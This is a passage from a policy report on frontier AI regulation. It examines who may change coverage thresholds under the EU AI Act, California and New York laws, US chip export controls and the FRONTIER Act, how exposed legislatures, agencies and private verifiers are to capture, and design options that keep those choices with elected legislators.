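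Even if agencies are safer when the stakes are high, politicians may not want to create them. In their 2005 paper on delegation, Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians tend to keep control of policies that attract useful campaign contributions, such as trade policy. As AI companies donate more, members of Congress have more reason to keep AI decisions for themselves. But they also have reason to delegate policies that might bring blame, and a policy meant to prevent a catastrophe is more likely than most to do so. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict whether Congress will delegate decisions about frontier AI.

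### Blocking a rule and shaping one

Which body is easier to capture depends partly on what a company wants. To kill a bill in Congress, it may need only a committee chair who never holds a vote, or 41 of the 100 senators who refuse to end debate. To get a special favour enacted, it normally needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. A company that wants no new rules can therefore get its way with a few allies in Congress. This fits what Wei's interviewees feared most.

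An agency is a better target for a company that wants to shape the details. Once a statute orders an agency to define an adequate audit, the agency has a harder time defending inaction, but a small change in the definition may be worth millions and attract no newspaper coverage. Tran and colleagues review research finding that businesses disproportionately influenced agencies' final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments accompanied no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a company's comments mainly to protect themselves in court, so frequent citations don't necessarily show that the company shaped the rule.

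Private verifiers are another target for capture. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license and supervise private regulators, and warns that these regulators might help their paying customers cheat. The advantage is that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. That advantage nearly disappears at the frontier, where there are only five to ten American developers and the Commerce Department might have to supervise as many IVOs as there are developers.

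Dickinson distrusts both legislatures and agencies, and would leave most new technology to courts applying general laws on harm, fraud and contracts. Lobbyists would then have fewer new statutes to influence. But courts mostly award compensation after an injury, which is little use if a disaster causes more damage than the developer can pay for.

Nobody can yet fairly compare how prone legislatures and independent agencies are to capture in frontier AI. Legislators have received most of the documented lobbying, but they have also made most of the rules. The Nvidia case concerns a department whose head answers to the president, so it is weak evidence against independent agencies. An independent export regulator might have resisted White House pressure more easily, although a president would probably have chosen its head.

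That appointment matters because independence also protects an official whom the industry has already won over. If a company secures a friendly regulator with a seven-year term, the public may have to put up with the result for the full term. Voters can replace the whole House of Representatives every two years. An industry may find a legislature easier to influence before an election, but voters can also undo that influence sooner if enough of them still care about AI when they vote.

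## Who may move the line in existing laws and bills

Coverage thresholds go out of date, so somebody has to be able to change them. Changing a threshold can release a company from its duties or impose them on another, so companies will lobby whoever has this power. Existing laws and bills give it to quite different people.

### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when better algorithms or hardware have made it out of date. The Commission would do this by a delegated act, a rule that changes part of a law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, would then have three months to object, and either could extend the period by another three. Either can block the change alone, but an objection needs the votes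 of 361 of Parliament's 720 members or a qualified majority of governments. In Parliament, being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against the objection.

The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power sooner.

The EU's treaties forbid legislators to delegate the essential elements of a law. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule is essential if adopting it requires political choices between conflicting interests, which is close to what this report calls a distributive choice. The Commission could probably move the threshold lawfully to keep up with better chips. If it did so mainly to spare small developers, somebody could argue that this was a political choice it had no right to make. The Commission has less need to lower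 the threshold than an American agency would, because it can designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

California has tried two approaches, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have had the state's Government Operations Agency reset the compute threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member board. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to the state senate's consent, and legislative leaders the other four. One seat was for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, so some affected groups would have voted on the threshold. Because the bill itself fixed a separate requirement that training cost more than $100 million, the agency could have exempted expensive models by raising the compute threshold but could not have covered cheaper ones by lowering it.

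SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but legislators can ignore its recommendation. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. If it recommended a lower threshold that day and legislators agreed by September, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

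New York's RAISE Act gives rule-making power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statute sets the threshold figures, and the power to carry out a law does not normally include the power to change them. But the office might be able to decide how developers count failed training runs, which would matter as much as a new threshold to a company just above or below the line.

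### Chip rules and secret benchmarks

Congress has kept much less control over chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which goods need an export licence, on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It also exempts export control rules from the usual requirement for public comment. The Commerce Department was therefore able to set caps on chip exports to individual countries in January 2025 and abandon them in May without Congress voting on either decision.

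The department has used the same kind of power against AI models. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. By the end of June the department had rescinded the controls, though it reserved the right to reconsider. A legislature could hardly have imposed or rescinded the controls so quickly, but it would probably have had to give its reasons before customers lost the models.

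In an executive order the same month, Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for identifying the models the government should examine before release, so outsiders cannot see where the line is. Because the reviews are voluntary, the secrecy does limited harm. If Congress made them compulsory and kept the benchmarks secret, voters could not find out which companies the government had spared.

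| Law or bill | Who can change the coverage line | What elected legislators can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, in either direction | Object within three to six months, or revoke the power |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency and board, for compute only | Choose or confirm board members; amend the law |
| SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice | Accept or ignore the advice |
| RAISE Act | Legislature, though a state office writes rules | Amend the law |
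| US chip rules | Commerce Department | Pass a new law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department, upwards only | Pass a new law |

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the bill text on Representative Trahan's website. Section 3(f) lets this official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. Each threshold must be at the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

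If models below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, the criterion would call for lowering it, but the official may only raise it. The review would not have to mention the problem, since its only required conclusion is whether to raise the thresholds.

Every use of this power would release a developer from a duty. If the compute threshold rose to 5 × 10^26, the invented start-up, whose model used 2 × 10^26, would have no federal duties. If the revenue threshold for the top tier rose from $5 billion to $40 billion, the giant, whose revenue was $30 billion over three years, would no longer need an independent verification organization (IVO). Both companies would have good reason to lobby the Under Secretary. People who wanted the law to cover more developers would have to persuade Congress, which is much harder.

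The bill also directs the official to consider a change's effect on "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6". Read literally, that phrase mainly covers the developers in the two higher tiers and the IVOs. The list doesn't mention customers or the people a model might endanger, although the general criterion about catastrophic risk protects them indirectly. The IVOs would lose business if the top threshold rose, so they might oppose an increase more effectively than the public could.

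A reasonable defence of the one-way power is that imposing a new duty is a serious use of government power, so perhaps only elected legislators should do it, while an official can safely lighten a burden that has become pointless. This limit would stop an ambitious Under Secretary from gradually extending the law to universities and small firms. But an official who lightens a developer's burden, for example by excusing it from independent checks, can increase the risk to people who did not agree to it.

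The one-way power poses the greatest risk if small models turn out to be dangerous. The bill's emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the Secretary of Commerce could not use one to stop the laboratory's model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, even if it was about to help somebody attack a city. The government might find another law to use, but it would lose time looking. States might not be able to help either, because the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a ban on new state requirements for AI developers on "frontier AI" transparency, audits and incident reports. It is unclear whether the ban would also protect a developer below the threshold.

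An Under Secretary who raised a threshold too far might also be unable to lower it again. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but a repeal here would lower the threshold, and the bill mentions only increases. Congress could fix most of these problems by letting the official raise or lower the compute threshold within a set range, say 10^25 to 10^27.

### An office without much behind it

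The bill would make the Under Secretary one of the most important AI regulators in the world, but it creates the post in a single line among the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The July bill also omits two provisions of the sponsors' June draft, which authorised $100 million a year for three years for an existing AI centre in the department and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.

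An office that could not afford its own engineers would have to rely on developers for much of the evidence in its threshold reviews. Employees could warn the office when a company's account was wrong, but they might lose their jobs for doing so. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill has a confidential reporting channel open to the public but omits the June draft's whistleblower protections.

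The president can dismiss the Secretary who chooses the agency's head, so this would not be an independent agency either. Voters who disliked a threshold decision could blame the president, but an industry with allies in the White House would also find it easier to get the threshold raised.

### From the agency to the verifiers

The Under Secretary would pass some of the hardest decisions to the IVOs. An applicant for a licence must submit a plan with its own benchmarks, metrics and methods for judging whether a developer controls catastrophic risk adequately. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels can advise on this if needed. A licensed IVO then uses its professional judgement to assess the very large developer that hires it.

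Fathom, which developed this approach to verification and so has an interest in it, argues that the technology moves too fast for Congress to write testing methods into law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods, and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work fails. This is a good argument about tests, because experience can show which method works, but it is weaker when a method also determines whose safety counts. If one IVO tested whether a model can attack the old equipment in rural water systems and another tested only modern equipment, a developer would have an obvious reason to hire the second.

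The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and must revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete. A large developer may not make an ordinary auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, and neither may have a financial stake in the other, but the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to later regulations.

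An IVO cannot fine a developer or stop a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems it can only recommend corrections. The bill sets a fine for a developer that fails to reply, but much of an IVO's power would depend on regulations, not yet written, that determine when a correction becomes compulsory.

The Under Secretary could also excuse the largest developers from their main duty, hiring an IVO, without changing a threshold. That duty begins a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets a licence. The bill sets a deadline of 180 days for the licensing regulations but none for granting a licence, so an official who rejected every applicant as inadequate, whether from caution or to please the industry, would postpone the duty indefinitely.

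### The bills at the start of December 2026

Trahan published a summary of her updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would require the Senate to confirm the head of the new office. Senators could then question a nominee about where the thresholds should be set, though they would not vote on later changes. A confirmation fight could leave the post empty past the deadlines for the first regulations.

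Her plan to let stricter state laws survive would matter more for the one-way power. If the Under Secretary raised the federal threshold to 5 × 10^26, the start-up would still have duties in California and New York. Those states could also lower their own thresholds if small models became dangerous. Lau and colleagues add that the rewrite would expand incident reporting, which might warn officials earlier that small models were becoming dangerous.

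On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the proposal is "built to adapt as the technology changes", but she doesn't say there whether Congress or an agency would adapt it. The sponsors released draft text for discussion on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

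The federal proposals had still not become law by late November (Tam, *United States*), and the current Congress has only a few weeks left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI package ready for a floor vote in December.

The next Congress may find it easier to agree on an AI bill than to enact it. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and a bill usually needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

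### What American courts require

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case about a president's power to adjust tariffs. The Court has used this nondelegation doctrine to strike down parts of statutes only in 1935, and has upheld a power to license broadcasters in the "public interest". The criteria in section 3(f) are more specific than "public interest", so the Court would probably uphold them.

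Delegation to private bodies is more open to legal challenge. In 1936 the Supreme Court rejected a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for the rest. But in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, it allowed a private company to help administer a telephone subsidy because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept the final say. IVOs look more like that company as long as officials approve their methods and only the government can punish a developer. A regulation that made every IVO recommendation binding, with no appeal to an official, would be easier to challenge.

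In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major-questions doctrine, holding that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Commerce therefore could not safely base a general licensing system for AI on an old law written for another purpose. The doctrine is much less of a problem for a power that Congress spells out, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

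Courts would also settle some questions that neither Congress nor the agency had answered. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is reasonable. If the Under Secretary classified the company behind the vets' chatbot as a frontier developer, a judge who read the definition differently could overturn that decision.

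Neither American doctrine depends on whether a decision favours one group over another. Congress could lawfully pass a statute that left an official to choose between start-ups and the people their models might harm. Whether elected legislators keep that choice therefore depends mostly on how they design the law.

### Four ways to keep the choice with legislators

Legislators could write the thresholds into the statute, require their own approval for changes, give the rules an expiry date, or set up a fund for people who lose from them. They could also combine these designs. The drawbacks in the table are judgements, since nobody has tried all four on frontier AI.

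| Design | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in statute | Changes may take years | Legislators depend on staff and outside advice | Heavy while a bill is pending, but fairly visible |
| Legislative approval of changes | Months, or less with a deadline | Officials draft and legislators judge | Companies can lobby both |
| Expiry dates | No delay until the rules run out | Forces a review, perhaps a hurried one | Returns at each renewal |
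| Compensation or access fund | Rules can start before payments do | Someone must judge who deserves money | Payers and recipients both lobby |

The simplest design is to write the threshold into statute, which makes legislators responsible for every change, but they may not make one. The federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years after 2009, and it lost value as prices rose without Congress ever voting to reduce it. A compute threshold would go out of date much faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft in June, and three months later no part of it had reached the House floor.

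Writing numbers into law also encourages legislators to trade favours. In 1930 Congress set tariffs on thousands of goods, and members voted for tariffs that protected industries in one another's districts. Four years later it let the president change those tariffs by up to half through trade agreements. Legislators kept control of the range but no longer had to vote on each product. The same method would suit compute thresholds, because Congress could set the highest and lowest acceptable figures and let officials adjust the threshold between them as the technology changes.

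**Legislative approval.** Congress cannot copy the EU's veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber may not cancel an executive decision by itself. Under the Congressional Review Act, both chambers can reject a new regulation by simple majority, but the president can veto the rejection, and will usually want to protect a rule his own administration issued. Congress would have more control if a change in the thresholds took effect only after both chambers approved it.

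This could take a long time unless the statute set a deadline and limited debate. For military base closures, a commission drew up a list of bases, and the whole list took effect unless Congress rejected it. Members could not remove their own district's base and keep the rest. An AI agency could similarly send Congress a complete set of thresholds for a vote within 60 days, with no amendments. Companies would still lobby the agency over what went into the package, but a senator could not add an exemption for one of them. If a change was urgent, the agency could apply it for those 60 days.

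Representative Pramila Jayapal would go much further, requiring Congress itself to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion, while a new federal authority approved smaller ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Elected politicians would therefore be ruling on individual companies rather than setting general rules. American states once granted corporate charters one at a time, and the practice produced so much favouritism and bribery that they replaced it with general laws open to any qualifying business. Congress might well have the same problems, because billions of dollars would be at stake on each vote.

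**Expiry dates.** An expiry date makes legislators return to a decision, and it favours whoever prefers the result if they do nothing. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, after which the states would have regained their powers unless Congress renewed the ban. Companies would therefore have had to win a second vote to keep it. If safety duties expire instead, companies need only stop the renewal.

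The right length is also hard to choose. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." A start-up deciding whether to build a five-year compliance system might think three years is too short.

A deadline does not guarantee a decision either. In June 2026, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance law, lapsed after Congress repeatedly failed to agree on its renewal, according to Lau and colleagues. Intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. A frontier law would also need its rules to stay in force for a time after a lapse, so that a developer is not free to stop guarding its weights on the day a vote fails. Legislators may also attach a renewal to a bill that has to pass, as they are trying to do with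 chip controls and the annual defence bill. That is faster, but it makes it harder for members to reject a bad provision without losing everything else.

A compensation and access fund would let legislators adopt a strict rule and help the people who lose from it. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund, because its fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. If the largest developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year and Congress charged them half of one percent of it, the resulting $500 million could pay for 25 start-ups' audits at $20 million each. The money could instead rent enough H100s, at $2 an hour each, for about three training runs of 10^26 operations, or replace old equipment in rural water systems.

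The telephone subsidy in the 2025 Supreme Court case is an existing example. Phone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which helps rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries get connected. Congress chose those groups in 1996, and the FCC decides how much to collect. The rate rose from under 6 percent of the relevant phone revenue in 2000 to more than 36 percent in 2025, partly because that revenue shrank. Companies usually pass the charge on to their customers. If an AI fund depended on a handful of developers and one failed, its rate could rise for the same reason.

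Congress could limit this by capping the rate and fixing each group's share in the statute. Engineers could then decide which water systems most needed new equipment, and accountants could check the start-ups' audit bills. If Congress created the fund without fixing the shares, the officials who ran it would have to decide how to divide the money between the start-ups and the rural towns.
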